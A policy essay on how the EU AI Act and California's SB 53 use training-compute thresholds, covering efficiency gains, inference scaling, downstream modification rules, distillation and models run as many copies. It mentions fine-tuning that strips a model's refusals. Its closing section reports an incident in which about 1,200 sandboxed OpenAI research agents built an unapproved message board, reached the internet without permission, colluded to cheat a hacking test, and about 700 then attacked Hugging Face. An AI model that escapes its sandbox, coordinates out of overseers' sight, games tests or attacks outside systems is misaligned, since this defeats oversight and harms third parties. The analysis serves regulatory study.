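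Epoch's list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, and GPT-5 took less, then OpenAI's best model in August 2025 would not have been a frontier model under SB 53. But the GPT-4.5 estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could easily be above the law's threshold of 10^26.

These cases are part of a longer trend. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. If a model reached some level of ability with 10^25 FLOP at the beginning of 2023, then by the central estimate a developer could match it three years later with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure would be 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end of the interval and 7 × 10^22 at the fast end. Ho and colleagues measured performance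 as error in predicting text, so the trend for an ability such as hacking could be different.

All three figures are well under the EU threshold, so the uncertainty about the rate hardly matters for coverage. At every rate in the interval, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 could be reached with less compute than the threshold by 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models in October 2026 trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. By Ho's central estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. If a closed model takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of hacking skill, an open-weight model could reach the same level half a year later with 8.5 × 10^24. The EU's safety duties would then apply to the closed model but not to the open one, which anyone could download and modify.

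The threshold still helps identify the leading models despite efficiency gains, because leading developers have mostly used those gains to build larger and better models instead of cheaper ones. Erben and colleagues described this pattern and asked what the threshold is for. If the aim is to learn early about abilities that no model has had before, it only has to catch the first model to reach them. If the aim is to cover every model with a dangerous ability, the threshold would have to fall each year as the ability took less compute to reach. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, suggests the first aim, but the Act's duties to reduce risk and protect the weights make more sense under the second.

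### One set of weights, different scores

A model's ability can increase after training if people use more computation each time it answers, which is called inference scaling. The simplest way is to let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Another is to have it try the same problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem only 5 per cent of the time, but a program can check whether a solution works, as is often possible in coding. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with 50. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but real ones seldom are, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

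Answering a question takes far less computation than training a model. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand times as much computation on one hard problem would be 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Neither law would count this computation, because it happens after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats inference scaling as a way to change a model's risk with no additional training compute.

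In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished two uses of inference. Developers can use it in the laboratory to turn a model's long attempts at problems into training material for the next version, and the EU's counting rules appear to include most of this compute. Customers can also use inference after release, and Ord expected that rapid growth in this second use would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds.

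Ord also found it somewhat reassuring that, if the best performance requires a lot of computation for each answer, the first systems to match skilled humans will be expensive to run, and fewer people will be able to use them at scale. Stolen weights would also be worth less to a thief without a data centre. These limits may not last long, because Epoch estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

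The software around a model, called its harness, matters as much as the time it gets to think. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests general reasoning, reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

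The foundation published both scores on the same day, so nothing about the model's training explains the 37-point difference. It treats the lower score as the one to use for comparing models. The higher score may be more relevant to a regulator, because it is closer to what a customer with the right software would get. A single benchmark can't show that harnesses matter this much everywhere, and memory features should help a lot on a puzzle test where the model must remember what it has already tried.

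The result also complicates using benchmarks, the obvious alternative to compute. When the Commission specifies the benchmarks that Article 51 calls for, it will have to decide which harness providers may use. Scores from a standard harness would understate what customers could do with the model, but providers allowed to choose their own would have a strong incentive to pick one that gave a lower score.

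Epoch ran into the same difficulty when compiling its list, and did not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models use extra inference, so their scores may not relate to training compute in the way older models' scores did.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique of compute thresholds predates most of this evidence. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that small models often overtake much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and had more than 20 times as many parameters. Techniques applied after pre-training can also improve a model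 while adding little to its total training compute. Setting a threshold also assumes that legislators can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, which nobody can do reliably.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) develops the objection for the period after o1. It starts from the premise that laws on frontier AI treat the scale of pre-training as a bottleneck that only a few companies can get through and that governments can watch. If companies gain more from reasoning at inference time, more of them can approach the frontier, and governments learn less by watching pre-training.

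California's advisers reached a similar view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that shaped SB 53, accepted that training compute is measurable, known early and open to outside checks. But it advised against using compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. It also considered generic thresholds based on developer size generally undesirable. Three months later, the legislature passed SB 53 with thresholds for both training compute and developer size.

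Evidence since 2024 has mostly confirmed Hooker's claims about how compute relates to ability, and DeepSeek-R1 illustrates them better than any example she had. But whether thresholds are likely to fail, as she concluded, depends on what they are meant to do, and their defenders expect less of them than she assumed.

Heim and Koessler proposed training compute only as a first filter, to be followed by evaluations. Such a filter can let in harmless models if the evaluations are cheap or the regulator can release those models quickly, but it must not miss the models that matter. It has done fairly well with the leading developers, as the flagship models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI up to mid-2025 all appear on Epoch's list. It has done worse with close followers such as R1 and with the leaders' own small models. These usually repeat abilities that a larger model showed first, so the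 filter gives a regulator some warning that such abilities exist, but it puts no duties on the follower's developer.

*Beyond Training* (2026) ends up in much the same place, with compute as a useful pre-screen at the training stage and no substitute for rules on what happens afterwards. It takes from Pistillo and Villalobos, two researchers who studied loopholes in compute thresholds, a list of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under one:

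- fine-tuning a smaller model;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding an existing model into a larger one;
- using far more inference than would normally be economical.

The Commission's counting rules cover expansion and much of the reuse, because they include the compute used to produce any weights that go into the new model. They also count fine-tuning, though it rarely adds enough compute to move a small model over the threshold. The rules don't cover the last item.

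### Raising the threshold

Defenders of thresholds also answer that a government can revise the number. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought the tier should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that the AI Office should review the threshold twice a year. Heim, a leading advocate of compute thresholds, was one of the study's four authors, so he had concluded by 2025 that the EU's threshold was too low.

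Kumar and Manning's median estimates are 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. By these forecasts, the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years to keep the tier at about two dozen models. It has been reviewing the current threshold for more than a year without changing it.

A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning examined one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would take in about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90 per cent range for a single year can run from 6 to 35. If Grok 4's training run were still the largest, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this rule, one company's decisions could change every developer's duties. If a single developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27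 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold, to 5 × 10^26, and almost every other known model would leave the tier without having become safer. Erben and colleagues suggested tying the threshold to the general trend in training compute as a more robust alternative.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of unremarkable models in the tier but leaves more capable ones outside it. By Ho's central estimate, a developer with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could match what would have taken about 2 × 10^27 in 2023, around a hundred times the compute of GPT-4. If the threshold were 10^26, that developer would have no systemic-risk duties for the model. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with familiar models are reasons to raise it.

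The evidence on model counts therefore supports revising the threshold, but only to match the number of models in the tier to the number of people available to supervise them. It doesn't support the idea that a well-chosen, up-to-date threshold would separate dangerous models from safe ones.

### Designating models below the threshold

If the threshold goes up, the Commission's power to designate individual models below it becomes more important. Erben and colleagues relied on this power when they argued that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect. The strongest published test case is ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains how the Commission could designate it under Article 51 using criteria other than compute, such as the specialised kind of data the model takes in and produces.

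The Commission's power to designate models is useful but weak for biological models such as ESM3. Training compute is a poor guide to these models' capabilities, because models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of it. Epoch's researchers looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so if one of these models is dangerous, only designation can bring it into the tier. But the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and the provider could challenge that in court before anyone considered the model's risk.

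Designation is legally simpler for R1 and similar models, since they are plainly general-purpose and the Commission could point to their benchmark scores. But it may come too late, because a follower with open weights can appear within months of the leader, and once people have downloaded the weights, a designation binds only the provider. No public record shows that the Commission has designated any model yet, so the case for relying on designation rests on what the Act permits. California lacks this option, because SB 53 has no way to cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable.

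None of these replies deals with inference. For models in the tier, the EU's Code of Practice handles it better than the threshold does, because the Code requires realistic testing and its signatories accept that risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when a model runs. A provider that tested Astra only with a weak harness would have trouble meeting that standard. But these duties apply only to models in the tier. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and customers run it with a good harness for hours on each problem, neither law requires anyone to test what the model can do under those conditions.

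## When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

Companies and individuals often build on models that somebody else trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) noted that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of existing ones. A medical software company might train an open-weight model further on clinical notes, and a hobbyist might train the same model to write like a favourite novelist. The law has to specify who is responsible for the modified model.

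In the EU, responsibility for a modified model depends mainly on who modified it. A provider can change its own model as much as it likes without creating a new one, but an outsider who changes it enough becomes the provider of a new model. California's statute has no separate rule for outsiders, so their position is unclear.

### The provider's own changes

The European Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because providers keep distilling, quantising and merging their models. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider, or someone working on its behalf, later develops from that run counts as the same model.

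Suppose a company has a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. After release, it fine-tunes a version for programmers, rounds the weights to make a version for laptops, and merges two variants into a third. The Commission treats all these versions as one model in the systemic-risk tier, even though customers see them as separate products with different names. The company must keep one set of technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

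This stops a provider from shedding its duties by renaming a version. It also means that further training by the provider, however extensive, never counts as creating a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law-firm summary, stresses. The provider sends no new notification for a much stronger version, so the AI Office depends on updated model reports to learn how much the model has changed.

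The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether a student model distilled from a provider's own parent model shares the parent's lifecycle and tier. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, which suggests that it does. But the counting rules exclude the parent's training from the student's total, and if the student also had a large pre-training run of its own, the provider could argue that a new lifecycle began there. The question matters because leading developers sell many small models of this kind.

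### The one-third rule

Anyone other than the original provider who changes a model is a downstream modifier. Under the Act's preamble, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

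Many modifiers won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't be expected to know and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the threshold for the kind of model they started from. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows that figure | Threshold if the modifier can't find or estimate it |
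|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 9 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Large model below the tier | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Model in the tier | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Very large model in the tier | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fixed values are never looser than the real ones, and for very large models they are far stricter. In the last row, a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute becomes a provider after using about a fiftieth of the compute that a modifier who knows it could use. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the limit stricter for companies that build on its model. A modifier near the fixed value has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, even roughly.

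It can be unclear who counts as the modifier. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, where the customer uploads data and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer could therefore remain responsible for versions fine-tuned on customers' data, as part of its model's lifecycle.

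A company whose modification crosses the threshold becomes a provider, with duties that depend on the original model. If that model was outside the tier, the duties cover only the modification. The company must document what it changed and which data it added, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the added data. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

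If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified one is presumed to be in it too. The new provider has to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation. Orrick summarises modifiers' duties as limited to the modification, but the guidelines state that limit only for documentation, copyright and training data. A company could hardly evaluate a modification without evaluating the resulting model. The first provider keeps all its duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

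### Two firms in succession

In a hypothetical case, a base model is trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so its one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Firm A adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP of further training and publishes the result. Firm B then adds another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to A's version.

Firm A isn't a provider, because it used only 30 per cent of the original compute, and firm B isn't one either. If "the original model" means the base model, B's threshold is 10^25, the same as A's. If it means the version B started from, which took 3.9 × 10^25 in total to train, the threshold rises to 1.3 × 10^25 and B falls further short of it. The guidelines don't specify which reading applies, and they have no rule for adding up successive changes.

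The model has now had 60 per cent more training compute than the version its original provider tested. If a single firm had added all of this 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have become a provider with the full systemic-risk duties. Under the looser reading, firms could keep adding compute indefinitely without any of them becoming a provider. Three firms in a row, each adding just under a third of the compute already used, could bring the model to nearly 2.4 times its original compute.

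A similar gap exists just below the tier. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The second company has used 31 per cent of the original compute, so it isn't a provider. But under the Commission's method for counting reused weights, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, over the systemic-risk threshold. The second company isn't a provider who could notify anyone, and the change wasn't made by the first. The same can happen to any model whose original training took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

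Few outsiders can afford training on this scale today. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet its criterion and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. But the rule is supposed to work when such spending becomes common.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked on this question for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and proposed measuring behaviour instead. A regulator would score the original and the altered model on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

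d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|

Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred this sum to a measure that takes only the largest single change, because successive changes accumulate in it. If A raises a model's reasoning score by 3 points and B raises it by 3 more, the distance from the base is 6. The regulator still has to compare B's version with the base rather than with A's version, or A's 3 points are not counted. They left the cut-off to policymakers.

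### Cheap changes with large effects

The more serious weakness concerns modifications that use hardly any compute. Williams and colleagues describe research in which modest further training removed a model's refusals of harmful requests but left most of its abilities intact. Another study found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken safeguards. One team also achieved a similar effect on GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, despite the service's checks.

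Most of these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models several generations old. Developers have since worked on sturdier safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm were also "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove the modification was to blame.

Even so, such changes use far less compute than the threshold. Tülu 405B's developers used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for preference training on Llama 3.1, while the threshold, a third of Llama's training compute, is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. They would have had to use about 25,000 times as much compute in that stage to become a provider.

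Modifications that use little compute can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others on compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques Davidson's team studied improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. For a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, a modifier might use 3 × 10^23 FLOP and match, on the benchmark in question, what 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training would have achieved. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts or software that lets the model use tools, involve no training, so the rule doesn't count them.

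The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission has some room to apply the underlying test of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A firm that used a trivial amount of compute to strip the safeguards from one of the most capable models would arguably have changed its systemic risk a great deal. In public, though, the Commission has treated the figure as the rule. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third. Press coverage such as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* presents the guidelines in much the same way. A small firm that relied on the FAQ would have a strong complaint if the Commission fined it under the broader test.

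Measuring behaviour wouldn't automatically help, because the comparison that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer measures what a model can do, and removing a model's safeguards leaves that roughly unchanged. They acknowledge that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest scoring propensities as well but leave that to future work.

### The Commission's reasons

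The Commission says it set the threshold this high partly so that most companies can build on existing models without becoming regulated providers. It also draws on EU product law, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may create a new product, but a small repair doesn't.

It adds that a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of data takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so a fixed number of FLOP would catch someone who trains a huge model on a little data and miss someone who trains a small model on a lot. This is a sound argument against a single fixed number, but it doesn't show that the fraction should be a third.

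The Commission bases this on its expectation that a modification of this size will change the model significantly and involve a lot of new data. For models in the tier, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modification would change the systemic risk, so the modifier should take over responsibility.

If the original provider is to be responsible for modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training compute, it ought to be able to foresee their effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. They also said that any use of compute as a proxy for behavioural change needs support from experiments that apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure the change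 in each. In their view, a threshold should be set only if the strength predicts the change. The Commission has published no such test of the one-third figure.

They also point out that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing something from it. A single compute threshold for both will therefore tend to be too high for removals, including the removal of safeguards.

However, lowering the threshold is not a good remedy. It would have to fall to about 0.001% to cover a change of Tülu's size, and it would then cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. A unit of 36 people couldn't supervise them all. Many modifiers also know too little about the underlying model to judge its risks, and Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups.

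They prefer to start with the original developer, which could test how easily modification would make its model dangerous, leave a safety margin for the modifications it expects, vet customers, and watch for prohibited fine-tuning. In one of their examples, the developer blocks fine-tuning above 10 per cent of the original compute or runs extra checks before allowing it. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. To identify those modifiers, they suggest combining specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, with general ones, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe that its changes are likely to raise the risk that far.

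Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must already consider how easily someone could strip out a model's safeguards. But vetting and monitoring work only while the developer keeps the weights private, so a developer that publishes them must rely on the choices it made before release.

Other parts of the AI Act apply to some modifiers regardless of compute. For high-risk products, such as a system that screens job applicants, a change counts as substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy report, notes that a system designed for a harmless use can enter the high-risk class when someone repurposes it. The test for substantial change depends on what changed and why, which is more sensible than counting operations. But it can't simply be applied to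 general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose, and it doesn't cover a person who strips a model's safeguards and puts the weights online without building a product.

### Modified models in California

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the American executive order of 2023 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. SB 53 resolves this question by including in a model's total both the original training run and any material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

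The law is less clear when another company developed the preceding model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. If the original run counts toward the start-up's total, the start-up has trained a frontier model and would have to publish a transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents. Every hobbyist who fine-tunes the same weights and shares the result would have to do the same.

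The statute's definition of a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy, supports the opposite conclusion. It covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the start-up used almost none. The better reading is that the start-up is not a frontier developer, which also fits the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. But the definition refers back to the sentence that includes the original run, so a court could read the two together and conclude that the start-up is one.

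The better reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be a provider because it used more than a third of the original compute.

A company that is already a frontier developer must publish a new report whenever it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The wording does not limit this duty to models the company trained itself, so such a company would seem to need to publish a report if it released a heavily altered version of a competitor's open-weight model.

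SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large frontier developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. It could choose a rule based on compute, test results or its own judgement, and it must then follow that rule. A smaller frontier developer needs no framework, so it can decide case by case without telling anyone how.

Under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30 per cent of the operations used to train a model at the bottom of the bill's range, 10^26, which is close to the EU's fraction. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, it is only 6 per cent. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much compute alone would have cost about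 $21 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference at first. With prices halving every two years, it would have begun to exempt some modifiers by about the end of 2026.

Below that threshold the modified version was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause or enable critical harm. This would have closed the gap that firms A and B fall into, because someone would always have been responsible for the model. But a developer who published its weights would have been responsible for strangers' changes that it could neither see nor undo. SB 53 dropped this arrangement and places no duty on the original developer that expressly covers other people's versions.

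### Models trained on another model's outputs

A separate firm can also buy or collect a model's answers and train a new model on them, without touching the original's weights. Since it hasn't modified the original, the one-third rule doesn't apply, and the firm is the provider of its own model.

Suppose the firm trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private outputs from a leading model with 400 billion active parameters, and generating them took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 7.1 × 10^24 is under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the firm has only the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data. It doesn't have to run the risk tests required of the leading model's provider or reproduce that provider's safeguards. The leading model's provider has no duties for the new model.

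The firm may struggle to calculate its total, because the guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and that data was generated on someone else's machines. If the leading model had four times as many active parameters, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, just short of the threshold. A closed developer doesn't publish the figure the firm would need.

The result changes if the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on the leading model's answers. The firm then counts as a modifier of the open-weight model, and its threshold is a third of that model's compute. If the open-weight model is outside the tier, the Commission's definition covers only computation that directly updates the weights, so generating the answers doesn't seem to count. Fine-tuning usually takes very little compute by comparison, so the firm probably isn't a provider of anything.

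California's rule for counting training compute doesn't mention training on another model's outputs. A model trained this way from fresh weights isn't a modification of a "preceding foundation model" in any natural sense, so the compute another company used to train the source model doesn't count toward the new model's total.

All of this depends on a regulator knowing where a model came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to avoid a threshold. If the base model's weights are open, an investigator can at least compare them with the modified model's. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers has no such trace in its weights, so the best evidence is likely to be the seller's records of who bought a trillion tokens.

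## What the duties reach when one model runs as many copies

Running more copies of a model increases how much it does without changing its weights. If one laboratory runs ten copies of a model and another runs ten thousand copies of the same model, each laboratory still has only one model under both the AI Act and SB 53.

### How each law treats a copy

In the EU, a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as the "first making available" of the model in the Union. The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples of this, and eight include the words "for the first time", whether the model reaches customers through online access, a download or a copy on their own machines. If a provider installs its model at a bank in March and at 400 other companies by December, it has placed the model on the market once, in March, and the later installations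 don't require a new notification.

The Commission regards a model as the same one "throughout its development, market availability, and use", so running more copies doesn't create a new model. The provider's documents and risk assessment therefore cover every copy.

Scale of use matters when a provider in the systemic-risk tier assesses its model, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the Union market due to a model's reach. But the Act sets no threshold for the number of running copies.

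Under California law, giving a customer permission to copy a frontier model counts as deploying it and requires a transparency report. The copies the customer then makes require nothing more. A developer that starts 10,000 copies in its own data centre hasn't deployed the model, because no third party is involved.

SB 53 comes closest to a rule about scale in its list of what a large developer's framework must describe. In AGORA's copy, the list includes how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively", so each company can draw the line in its own framework, though ten thousand copies working all day would surely qualify and one engineer's occasional questions wouldn't.

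### The computation that 8,000 copies use

A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, at two operations per parameter. At 50 tokens a second, one copy uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP a second, or about 1.26 × 10^21 in a year of continuous running. The number of copies that would use as much computation in a year as the EU threshold is therefore:

10^25 ÷ (1.26 × 10^21) ≈ 8,000

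About 80,000 copies would reach California's figure of 10^26. Neither law counts any of this computation, because it leaves the weights as they were.

In that year the 8,000 copies would write about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly four-fifths of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. If the provider kept this text private and trained its next model on it, the Commission's counting rules would add the whole 10^25 FLOP used to generate it to the next model's total. If the copies spent the year answering customers' emails instead, their compute would add nothing. The distinction is reasonable for a measure of a model's capability, but it means that neither threshold measures how much work the model does.

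The calculation is rough because a mixture-of-experts model would use less computation per token than the formula assumes, and reading long inputs would take more. The number of copies also depends on what counts as a copy. A server can hold one set of weights in memory and work on many conversations at once, so counting sets of weights would give a much smaller number than counting conversations. A law that limited copies would have to specify which to count.

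In practice, hardware limits how many copies can run, though the law does not. Together, the 8,000 copies need 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP a second, the peak speed of about 320 Nvidia H100s. Processors usually run well below their peak when they generate text, and at a tenth of peak speed the copies would need about 3,200 H100s. A small company would struggle to pay for that many, but a leading developer could set them aside without much trouble.

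### Several models that each stay below the threshold

Suppose a company trains four models separately, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. One plans, one writes code, one operates a web browser, and one checks the others' work. The company sells them as a single service. Their combined training compute is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold, but compute is counted separately for each model, so none enters the tier automatically.

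Merging the weights of two of these models would put the merged model in the tier, because the Commission would add their training compute together. It would not add the totals if the same two models only sent each other messages, even if the pair worked better than the merged model.

The Act's rules on AI systems may still apply to the service, depending on what customers use it for. The Commission could also designate one of the models, though not the team as a whole, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

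California's SB 53 wouldn't apply to this company, which has never trained a frontier model. Even frontier developers don't have to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, although the law encourages them to.

It is less clear how much a team of weaker models gains by working together. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of AI agents achieving more as a group than alone, and its agents ran on models at or near the frontier. It doesn't show that four middling models can match a strong one, so the gap in the law may matter less than one would expect from the arithmetic.

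### What rules on the weights do well

Copies of the same weights have the same abilities and flaws, so a provider that tests a model thoroughly learns about every copy, and the tests cost the same however many copies there are. If testers find that the model will help someone culture a dangerous pathogen, the provider can retrain it and replace the weights on its servers, which fixes every copy it hosts. No regulator could inspect thousands of copies one by one, especially not an evaluation unit with 36 staff.

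Protecting the weights also prevents unauthorised copies. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief with that drive could run as many copies as their hardware allowed, without the provider's monitoring. The EU's duty to secure the model is therefore one of the most useful in the tier. SB 53's requirement that large developers explain how they secure unreleased weights is useful for the same reason.

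Evaluations are weaker evidence about rare behaviour than about common behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. Testers who gave it 1,000 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. If 8,000 copies each completed 100 tasks a day, it would happen about eight times a day. Evaluators can allow for heavy use by running more tests or leaving a wider safety margin.

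Copies that pass on what they find are harder to allow for. If one copy stumbles on a way around a safeguard and leaves instructions where the others can read them, behaviour that was rare in testing can become common within hours. Something like this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never intended to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. During its training in May and June, most agents were supposed to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). On 12 May, one agent left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking whether others had a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the store became a message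 board.

OpenAI trains some agents to share out work using approved tools, and it believes the unapproved messages generalised from that training. The messages became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the model.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who dealt with an outage of the package store on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and restarted their tests of how well the models could hack. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

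The hacking test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents seldom gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026) summarized the main figures. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board to help one another cheat on the test. Within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked across the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept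 it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that earlier accounts had suggested one or two attackers. So the public didn't know how many copies had taken part for more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

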